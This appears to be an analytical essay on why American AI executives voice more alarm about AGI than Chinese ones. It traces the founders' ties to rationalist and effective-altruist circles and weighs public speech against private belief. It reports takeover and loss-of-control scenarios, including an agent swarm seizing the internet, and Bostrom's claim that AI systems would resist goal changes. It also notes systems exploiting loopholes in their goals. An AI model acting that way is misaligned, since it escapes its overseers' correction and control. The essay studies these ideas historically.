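# Why American and Chinese AI executives differ on the risks of AGI: networks, reading and culture

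## How can a difference in belief be told from a difference in speech?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Several of the American executives trying to build it say in public that it could end in catastrophe. Chinese executives with the same goal rarely do. One explanation is that the Americans came up through circles that had worried about intelligent machines for years, while the Chinese read other books and learned from other people. To test that explanation, we must first establish whether the two groups believe different things or believe much the same and differ in what they say in public.

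On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes his worry that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own over many steps, could take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Xu Zhijun, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, gave a different view in October, reported in 凤凰网's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), a news item about the American calls for a slowdown. He said that people in the Chinese market probably feel the risks of AI much less than Americans do. He thought Chinese developers should catch up first, and that once their technology was good enough, they would be able to perceive the dangers and would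 judge them as the American companies do.

Taken at his word, Xu did not deny the danger but described a real difference in belief, which he attributed to China's place in the race and predicted would disappear. But he was speaking in public, for a company that makes the chips Chinese developers would use to catch up. Amodei's sincerity can be questioned in the same way. Berkowitz also quoted the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who replied that the essay made a case for concentrating technological and economic power in Anthropic's hands.

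### The companies and the people

Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Jakub Pachocki is its chief scientist. Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Daniela is its president. Musk helped found OpenAI and later started his own AI company. Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis, is harder to classify because Google has owned it since 2014, but its founders set it up in London in 2010 and it is still based there. Its ownership puts it with the American companies, but an argument about what its founders read and whom they knew has to cover Britain too.

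These companies do not represent American technology as a whole. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia have tended to play down or dismiss the risk of extinction. The contrast is therefore between a few specialised AI companies and almost everyone else, which makes an explanation based only on nationality less plausible.

CNA's *The faces behind China's AI rise* (2026) profiles the leaders of three younger Chinese companies: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Tang Jie of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. China also has much larger firms, such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, for which AI is one business among several.

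### Four beliefs that people run together

A few terms recur in what these executives say about risk. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI. If that process keeps accelerating, the result is an intelligence explosion. Loss of control is the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and nobody can stop it. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

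People in the industry call someone "AGI-pilled" who takes all this seriously. The slang covers at least four beliefs:

1. AGI is possible.
2. AGI is near.
3. Superintelligence will follow from it.
4. Such a system could escape human control.

Someone can accept that AGI is possible and near and still think engineers will always be able to switch it off. That combination of beliefs may be common in China. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), a set of interviews with China specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot both name AGI as their goal. He adds that Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can leave the hard problems of alignment (making an AI system's aims match its makers' intentions) to the Americans and use the results. A company can plan this way only if it expects those problems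 to be solvable.

Belief in superintelligence seems to be rarer than belief in AGI at Chinese AI companies. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that these companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, is one exception. He said in a 2025 speech that AI would go beyond AGI to a superintelligence able to improve itself. The newsletter essay *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* calls him China's first evangelist for the idea.

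According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Beijing would probably respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. On that view, the state's power over networks and people is the safeguard. Tang Jie of Z.ai, however, seems to think control would be harder. Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (2026) reports that he regards recursive self-improvement as a critical pathway to AGI and thinks it would create new risks for human oversight.

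An executive can hold some of the four beliefs without the others. Amodei's warning about the internet involves loss of control without superintelligence and, as yet, without extinction. It concerns agents only somewhat more capable than those of 2026, and the harm he put a figure on was hundreds of billions of dollars. Someone can also expect superintelligence and think it will be obedient. Asking executives only whether they "believe in AGI", in a survey or an interview, therefore leaves most of what matters about risk unanswered.

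Different expectations about pace also complicate the comparison. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds in ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that more and more Chinese scientists see self-improvement as a promising route to AGI. They tend to expect a gradual process that depends on robots learning from the physical world, while Silicon Valley tends to expect a sudden intelligence explosion within software. Someone who expects gradual progress has less reason to fear a sudden loss of control, even if he agrees with his American counterparts about the eventual outcome.

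Translation can also create or hide differences. Qian notes that in 2017 the Chinese government's phrase 通用人工智能 could safely be read as "general-purpose AI"; by 2026 the Five-Year Plan distinguished it from general-purpose large models, which brings its meaning much closer to AGI. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, points out that 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese executive who promises attention to 安全 might have in mind a runaway system, a data leak or a politically awkward answer from a chatbot.

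### What the lineage explanation claims

According to the lineage explanation, executives' views on AI risk come from the networks they belonged to and the texts they read. For American executives, the explanation involves three overlapping groups. The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing and the internet forum LessWrong, and focuses on clear reasoning and the dangers of AI. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and some of them made AI risk a priority. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world suddenly, and usually welcome the prospect.

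On the Chinese side, the explanation is based on a different tech canon, the books and stories that a technology elite reads, cites and borrows vocabulary from. Some versions also include the Industrial Party (工业党), which is not a political party but an online school of thought whose adherents see industry and engineering as the basis of national strength.

Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

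1. The American networks carried a distinct belief about the danger of advanced AI, one that was not already common among people who worked with computers.
2. The founders and heads of the American companies met that belief.
3. Meeting it changed their minds.
4. Their Chinese counterparts did not meet it.
5. Nothing else would have given it to the Chinese executives.

The easiest part to document is that the American executives encountered the belief, since people leave records of what they read and whom they funded. Establishing whether it changed their minds is much harder. Members of a network may agree because the network persuaded them (influence) or because it attracted people who already agreed (selection), and the membership list would look the same in both cases.

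The fifth premise gets the least attention, but the explanation fails without it. If anyone who watches a model become too capable for its tests will start to worry, whatever they have read, then the networks made the Americans worry sooner and the Chinese will eventually worry too. Xu predicted roughly this. If he is right, intellectual ancestry explains a delay of some years but very little about what the two groups will eventually believe.

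Chinese figures who do voice alarm pose a problem for the argument. They include Tang and Zhang Hongjiang, a partner at the venture capital firm Source Code Capital, who argued in Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* that the industry should put less effort into extending what models can do and more into testing whether they are reliable and secure. Either such people encountered the American networks' ideas, in which case those ideas did reach China, or they became worried in some other way, in which case the networks are not the only source of the worry. A defender can fairly reply that the explanation concerns tendencies, so exceptions don't undermine it as long as they stay few.

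In a weaker form of the explanation, the networks transmitted only a vocabulary. American and Chinese executives might feel much the same unease about machines they do not fully understand, but the Americans would have inherited phrases for it, such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes leading researchers who routinely trade such estimates, often of 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far more. An engineer from outside that culture might never think to give an estimate, so we could infer little about his fears from his silence.

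A person can share much of the worry about AI while rejecting much of the language others use to express it, as Amodei (2026) does in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He describes the dangers at length but rejects "doomerism", by which he means thinking about them in a quasi-religious way. He also complains of voices in 2023 and 2024 whose language was reminiscent of religion or science fiction.

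If executives got their beliefs about AGI risk from their networks, the Americans and the Chinese should still differ both in what they say among friends and in how much they are willing to spend on safety. If they picked up only a way of talking about the risk, most of that difference should disappear in private.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace describes a difference in interpretation, which lies between a difference in belief and a difference in speech. In Thompson's interviews, he argues that Americans have always understood AI in terms of AGI, so they treat every accident and every solved mathematics problem as evidence about how close AGI is. He says China's political leadership looks at the same events without that conclusion in mind. On this account, people in a network pass on a habit of interpretation, which would produce different beliefs over time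 even in people who started with the same ones. Sheehan was speaking of political leaders, though, and company founders may well be closer to the American habit.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification in 1987 and built a theory on it in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. A person's private preference is what he would express without social pressure, and his public preference is what he conveys to others. Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes the book's definition of preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference".

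Kuran distinguishes preference falsification from self-censorship, which is only withholding one's view. A founder who fears loss of control is censoring himself if he never mentions it, and falsifying if he tells an audience that AI is a tool like any other. Kuran uses "knowledge falsification" for misrepresenting what one knows or believes to be true, usually to make a false preference convincing. Much of the dispute about AI executives concerns knowledge falsification, because "the system could escape control" is a claim about the world rather than a preference.

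Pressure can make executives sound more or less worried about AGI than they are. Political limits on speech may keep a Chinese executive from sounding alarmed. An American executive may find it awkward to sound calm when colleagues, recruits and friends all take the danger for granted, or to sound worried when there are investors to please.

In Kuran's theory, a difference in speech can become a difference in belief, which blurs the line between the two. People cannot think through every question alone, so they take much of what they privately believe from what others say in public. If everyone who is worried keeps quiet, newcomers never hear the arguments, and after some years people are silent because they are not worried.

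### A worked example

Public statements can be badly misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that half of the executives in each country believe that advanced AI could escape control, and that 80% of these believers say so in public in the United States but only 10% do in China. A few non-believers also say so, perhaps to win attention or please a regulator. They make up 5% of non-believers in the United States and 2% in China.

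The share of American executives who voice alarm is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, or 42.5%. In China it is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06, or 6%. A newspaper that counted statements would report that American executives are seven times as worried as Chinese ones, although the example assumes that their beliefs are identical.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, then gives the chance that a particular executive is a believer. For a silent American, this is the share of all American executives who believe and stay silent (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1) divided by the share who stay silent for any reason (0.575), or about 17%. For a silent Chinese executive, it is 0.45 divided by 0.94, or about 48%.

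| Invented example | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Executives who believe in the danger | 50% | 50% |
| Executives who voice alarm | 42.5% | 6% |
| Chance that a silent executive believes | about 17% | about 48% |
| Chance that an alarmed executive believes | about 94% | about 83% |

An American executive's silence is therefore evidence that they don't believe in the risk, since most who did would have spoken. A Chinese executive's silence lowers the estimated probability of belief only from 50% to 48%. Speech is informative in both countries, and the rare Chinese executive who voices alarm is probably sincere.

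A critic could attack the assumptions behind these results from two sides. Palihapitiya's suspicion that warnings are good for business implies that the American figure of 0.05 is far too low. If half of American non-believers would sound the alarm, rather than 5%, the chance that an alarmed American believes what he says falls from 94% to about 62%.

The example assumes that American and Chinese executives hold the same beliefs. If Chinese executives instead spoke exactly as freely as Americans, a 6% rate of public alarm would mean that only about 1.3% of them believe in the danger. The same 6% could therefore come from a country where half the executives are worried or from one where hardly any are, and counting more public statements cannot show which is true.

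### Which evidence counts for more

Telling a difference in belief from a difference in speech requires evidence that depends less on what a person can safely say. Four kinds are available. Roughly from strongest to weakest, they are private remarks, actions that require sacrifice, anonymous surveys and public statements.

Private remarks come first because they record the executives themselves talking about AGI with much of the public pressure gone. They can also be detailed enough to show which of the four beliefs the speaker holds. The obvious Chinese example is the leaked transcript of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with investors in May 2026. An institution that had invested in DeepSeek confirmed to 李 and 温 that the transcript was genuine (*7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 2026). But private remarks are also shaped by their audience, and a founder talking to investors has good reason to sound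 ambitious and little reason to dwell on how the project might go wrong.

The next kind of evidence is sacrifice, since people seldom give something up for a belief they do not hold. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his departure in the week when these arguments reached the wider public. Giving up such a job is a large sacrifice, though it is evidence of what he believes, not of what his employers believe. Amodei promised in his September essay to give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and OpenAI had said a month earlier that it would slow work on a new model because of cybersecurity concerns. Both steps require some sacrifice from the companies, but they might also win goodwill from regulators.

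An act that nobody advertises is better evidence of belief. Lee cites a report that DeepSeek tests its models for frontier risks, the severe dangers specific to the most advanced systems, but does not publish the results. DeepSeek can hardly be running these tests to impress the public, though it may want to impress officials.

An executive's failure to make a sacrifice for a stated belief is much weaker evidence of what he believes than a sacrifice would be. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead regardless of the consequences "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", and he remained chief scientist of a company in the race. That could mean he does not quite believe it, but it could equally mean he believes it and thinks that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone else.

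Anonymous surveys remove the fear of exposure, and the effect can be large. Econlib describes confidential interviews with 1,452 students at two American universities, 88% of whom said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they really did. Researchers can also use a list experiment, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with, not which ones. Half of them see a list with one sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with that statement.

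Such methods need hundreds of respondents, but only a handful of people head the leading AI companies, and nobody can promise anonymity to a group that small. In practice, surveys reach researchers and engineers, whose views may differ from those of the people who run the companies. Surveys therefore rank below private remarks and acts that require a sacrifice here, although they might well rank first for a large population.

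Public statements are the weakest evidence of belief, and they make up nearly all of the record. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) notes that the Amodei siblings and two other founders of Anthropic, Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction. Signing carries little risk when one's peers are signing too. A public statement is the best evidence when it goes against the pressure on the speaker, so a sentence from Tang Jie about human oversight may deserve more weight than another warning from an executive in San Francisco. Even then, one should ask what else the speaker gains, because a founder who warns that self-improving AI will be hard to oversee is also telling the market that his company expects to build it.

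## How did the idea of dangerous superintelligence reach the founders of American AI companies?

The fear that machines might escape human control is about as old as the electronic computer, and some of the field's founders were the first to voice it. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing, the British mathematician who worked out much of the theory behind the computer, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He took the idea from *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and animals), raised the same fear in a 1960 essay. In a passage quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, he warned that as machines came to work at "a higher and higher psychological level", the catastrophe of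 their dominance would come nearer. He worried that a machine might act too fast for anyone to step in, and said people had better be sure beforehand that they had given it the purpose they want.

Neither man explained in any detail how machines would become so much more capable than their makers. The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, proposed a mechanism.

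### Good's intelligence explosion

Good published his argument in 1965. It has five steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it could also design something better than itself.
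4. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The proviso in the last step covers most of what later writers worried about. In a 1959 report, Good had written more bluntly that the explosion could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He still favoured building them. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He reversed his view only in old age, in a 1998 autobiographical note that the writer James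 Barrat later made public. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would prevent anyone from stopping the machines.

Good's steps establish that improvement could continue but not how fast. Suppose the first redesign raises a machine's ability by 10 points and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before. The total gain then approaches 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20 points. If each redesign adds 90% as much as the last, the limit is 100 points. The total grows without bound only if each redesign adds at least as much as the one before, and even then the pace depends on how long a redesign takes. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) builds directly on Good's paragraph and treats the size of these returns as an open problem. People who expect a sudden explosion and people who expect gradual progress disagree largely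 about how much each redesign would add compared with the one before.

Like the rationalists who later took up his argument, Good was a Bayesian, meaning that he started from a personal degree of belief and revised it as evidence came in. According to Gizmodo, he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new data. The custom of putting a number on the chance of catastrophe also comes from Bayesian statistics.

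### The hopeful and the alarmed part ways

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, the singularity. In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He thought human extinction was one possible outcome. He doubted that governments could prevent the singularity, because every advance in automation gave its owner too great an advantage over rivals to give up.

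His readers included the Extropians, a mostly Californian circle of libertarian technologists who hoped that technology would defeat ageing and death. They had a magazine from 1988 and then an email list, where Yudkowsky and the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom both wrote in the 1990s. The best-known optimist was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose *The Singularity Is Near* appeared in 2005. *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, describes the book as some 650 pages about a utopian moment when artificial intelligence surpasses human intelligence and merges with it. If people become part of the superintelligence, they have much less reason to fear losing control to it.

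Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, when he was 20, to hasten the singularity, which he expected to go well. Within a few years he had concluded that a superintelligence would not be benevolent unless somebody worked out how to make it so. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. It treated Good's explosion and the singularity of Vinge and Kurzweil as the same event.

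Bostrom developed the alarmed view most fully. His 2003 thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser, describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it uses up everything, including people, to make more. *Superintelligence* (2014) made two claims that explain why such a machine is conceivable. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system need not share human values. The second is that almost any goal gives a system reasons to preserve itself, acquire resources and resist changes to that goal. If Good was also right about the speed, the first such system might become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed the mistake.

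The two camps shared an organisation for years. Kurzweil sat on the Singularity Institute's board, and both optimists and pessimists spoke at its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, so a founder who attended could have come away with either view. The camps formally separated in December 2012, when the institute sold the conference and the Singularity name to Singularity University, a business-minded school that Kurzweil had co-founded. A month later, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

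Yudkowsky reached a larger audience through his writing. In 2009 he started LessWrong, which grew out of his long series of blog posts on reasoning, and in 2010 he began publishing a novel-length work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's most prominent safety researchers say these writings led them to join the field. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* describes LessWrong in the 2010s as the place to take AGI seriously before the mainstream did.

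The lineage explanation requires this network to have carried a distinct belief. People outside the network also had the basic idea. Marvin Minsky, a founder of academic AI, predicted in 1966 that self-improving programs would set off a rapid evolutionary process. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned in *Wired* that robotics and other new technologies could make humans an endangered species, though a conversation with Kurzweil had started him worrying. The network's own contribution was to treat the danger as a practical problem that deserved careers and money. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote off this work as "very fringe".

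### Effective altruism turns to AI

Effective altruism began with a focus on global poverty. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, two young employees of the hedge fund Bridgewater, founded GiveWell to find the charities that did the most good per dollar. Around 2009 a group of Oxford philosophers began asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to such charities. Some of the philosophers also argued that so many people might live in the future that even a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth a great deal. This reasoning, called longtermism, helped make AI one of the movement's priorities.

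Karnofsky resisted at first. In 2012 he posted a long critique on LessWrong explaining why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. By 2015 he had come to think that AI risk deserved serious money. The next year Open Philanthropy, the foundation he was building with the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, made AI risk a priority. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years to Yudkowsky's institute.

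The sums have grown a good deal since. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, according to Transformer. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. But the first of the leading companies already existed when this funding began.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had known people in these circles for a decade. Around 2000 he worked for Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later directed research at the Singularity Institute. When Goertzel needed a title for a book he was editing, Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence". Legg called his 2008 doctoral thesis *Machine Super Intelligence*, and the institute awarded him a $10,000 prize. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, he ranked AI as the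 century's number one risk. He said the chance of it causing human extinction soon after reaching roughly human level was maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate.

Legg's record therefore includes employment, a little money and stated agreement. His is the clearest case at any of the four companies, because he was writing about superintelligence before he had a company to promote.

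The early evidence about Hassabis mainly concerns funding. He and Legg both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, which the investor Peter Thiel helped to pay for. According to the database LittleSis, Hassabis met Thiel there and secured his backing for DeepMind. Hassabis has since said that he went hoping to reach Thiel and caught his interest by talking about chess. A scientist who wanted money for general AI in 2010 had few other places to look, so his attendance is weak evidence of what he thought of Yudkowsky's warnings.

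Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian engineer who helped build Skype, also invested in DeepMind. He has said that his fund joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1%, correcting histories that sometimes present him and Thiel as the pair who launched the company. Tallinn had become concerned about AI risk after reading Yudkowsky, so his investment is good evidence of his own belief. Thiel supported Yudkowsky's institute for years but later became a scornful critic of AI alarm. An investment alone does not show that the investor passed his beliefs on to the founders.

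When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military use of their technology. Because these conditions could have put off a buyer, they are better evidence of concern than attendance at a conference. Hassabis still uses the old vocabulary, and he evidently shares both Kurzweil's hope and Bostrom's fear. In a public conversation reported by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he predicted that in ten years people would realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", but he also worried about a race to the bottom among the companies.

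### OpenAI

Elon Musk got to know Hassabis in 2012, and by several accounts Hassabis alerted him to the possible dangers of AI. Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and in June 2014 he told CNBC that he put money into AI companies to keep an eye on a technology that might have a dangerous outcome. *Superintelligence* came out the following month, so it cannot have been the source of his worry. In August he recommended the book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In January 2015 he gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk that Tallinn had co-founded.

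In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he praised Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic. In the second part of the post, he thanked several people for reading drafts, including Dario Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running Yudkowsky's institute. All three were close to effective altruism or the rationalists.

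Rivalry was also part of the motive. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in court, Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Either a believer in Bostrom's argument or an ambitious investor who disliked Google's lead might reason this way.

Eight years later, in February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone to accelerate AGI. He said that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI", had helped DeepMind get funded, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly mocking Yudkowsky, who wanted the opposite, but he was also describing the spread of interest in AGI rather than fear of it. Yudkowsky's essays claimed that superintelligence was achievable and that it would probably be fatal, and a reader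 could be excited by the first claim and only mildly troubled by the second.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, had at least two contacts with these circles. Justen reports that he organised a LessWrong reading group while working at the payments company Stripe. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of *The Wall Street Journal* report, in a 2026 article carried by To Vima, that Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and her fiancé Karnofsky shared a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco in 2016. They write that Brockman, who knew Daniela from Stripe, often visited and became interested in some of the ideas behind effective altruism through Karnofsky.

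In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, eight times what it gave MIRI that autumn. Karnofsky received a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei.

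The grant made up a little under a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI collected in donations. In the discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a contributor who had gone through messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the money. The contributor thought it more likely that OpenAI would have raised funds and created its for-profit arm sooner. Another contributor wondered whether OpenAI would then have achieved enough to win Microsoft's $1 billion investment in 2019. The grant gave effective altruists a voice in the company, but OpenAI was already more than a year old by then, so the grant cannot explain why the founders started it.

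That influence proved weaker than it looked. Four directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. One of them, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy, and another, Tasha McCauley, had served on the board of an effective-altruist charity. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has the most ties to effective altruism, and they began with charity rather than AI. According to Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that treats the rationalists as a cult, Dario Amodei came across GiveWell's blog in 2008 as a doctoral student at Princeton. The next year he gave $10,000 through GiveWell for medical work in Africa and began recommending it to friends and family. Huxiu presents this as the start of a long plan that ended in Anthropic, but the dates suggest less planning.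 Karnofsky was still turning down the Singularity Institute in 2012, so he and Amodei became friends over charity several years before Karnofsky took up AI risk.

By 2016 they were arguing about AI at home. Hagey and Jin recount a debate early that year in which Brockman said that the makers of such a technology had to tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it might be unwise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei would have told the government first. In June, while still at Google, Amodei published a paper with Christiano, the future Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah and three others. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described practical ways a machine-learning system could misbehave, such as by finding a loophole in its stated goal, and said that nobody needed to invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents. By then Amodei shared the movement's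 concern but already avoided some of its language, as he did again in his 2026 essay against "doomerism".

The Amodeis and nearly a dozen colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Their shared beliefs may explain why they stayed together, and concern about safety was one reason they left, but personal grievances also help explain the departure. Hagey and Jin document years of quarrels over power and credit. Amodei refused to let Brockman work on the language models, resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama, and eventually insisted on reporting directly to the board. In his last weeks at OpenAI, he wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which try to do good by selling products, with "public-good" companies, which study the dangers of AGI. He thought the ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

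Anthropic's first investors came largely from the same circles. In May 2021 the company announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Tallinn, with Moskovitz and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among the backers, according to the online history Neuron Makers. Anthropic had no product yet, so Tallinn and Moskovitz were betting mainly on the people and their purpose. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire who was then effective altruism's most famous donor and later went to prison for fraud, invested about $500 million. Amazon and Google have since invested far more, for ordinary commercial reasons.

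Anthropic's hiring and governance also suggest ties to effective altruism. In 2023 the company named the first five trustees of a body with the power to elect some of its directors. They included Christiano, as well as a former managing director of GiveWell and the head of one of the main effective-altruist organisations. Karnofsky joined the staff in 2025. When the company went public in November 2026, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that the listing had enriched many employees who were effective altruists, were "hiding in plain sight", or were at least curious about the movement.

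The founders keep their distance from the effective altruism label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the terminology and had the impression that it was a bit outdated. Critics found this hard to believe, given whom she married. Bankman-Fried's disgrace had given people a reason to avoid the name. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast discussion published by Hendrix (2024), Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community, says she has seen people on its forums advise each other not to mention a project's ties to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei rejected the name but not the worry about AI, since she had signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

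Irene Zhang, an analyst of Chinese technology, also traces the earnestness of the American debate mainly to effective altruism in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). Zhang argues that people who know the Bay Area readily believe that Dario Amodei means what he says.

### xAI

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2022 he recommended *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism by the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, as "a close match for my philosophy". He founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser to the company.

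xAI's ties are thus mostly Musk's own: reading, donations, professed agreement and one adviser. His remedy, however, owes little to Bostrom. He said that an AI built to be as curious as possible about the universe would keep humanity around because people are interesting. Bostrom's argument gives no reason to expect that, since a curious machine might also find people interesting to experiment on. Musk accepted the network's diagnosis while making up his own cure, and the alarm he had voiced for nine years did not keep him from entering the race.

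The philosopher Émile Torres spent ten years in these movements before turning against them. In the discussion that Hendrix published, Torres says that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all emerged directly from a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and that without it we would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now. The documents support the ties but not the claim about what would have happened without these ideologies, because ambitions to build general machine intelligence go back to Turing and Minsky. Torres also concedes that many people at these companies reject the worldview or do not know how close they are to it.

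### How researchers have studied the network

Most of what we know about the founders comes from journalists, court records and the founders' own posts. Social scientists have mainly studied the wider community of researchers and funders. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, published in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, is one such study. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff and other researchers linked to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy started it in 2022, when the field was receiving large sums of Bankman-Fried's money.

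An epistemic culture, in the sense they borrow from sociology, is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and passes it on. Ahmed (2023), in *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture*, explains the method. The team read the founding texts on existential risk and traced their links to longtermism and effective altruism. They then identified which research, fellowships and institutions funders were paying for, with Bankman-Fried's grant-making fund as a starting point, and described what that money produced. They found a tightly connected set of communities held together by four activities:

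- **Online forums and career advice.** A student might read *Superintelligence*, join the debates on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, and find a job through the careers charity 80,000 Hours.
- **Forecasting.** Funders pay people to predict AI progress, and when a model beats the forecast, some members take it as a reason to spend more on safety.
- **Safety research.** Much of it circulates on forums, without formal peer review.
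- **Prize competitions.** Some offer up to $1 million, increasingly at mainstream computer science conferences.

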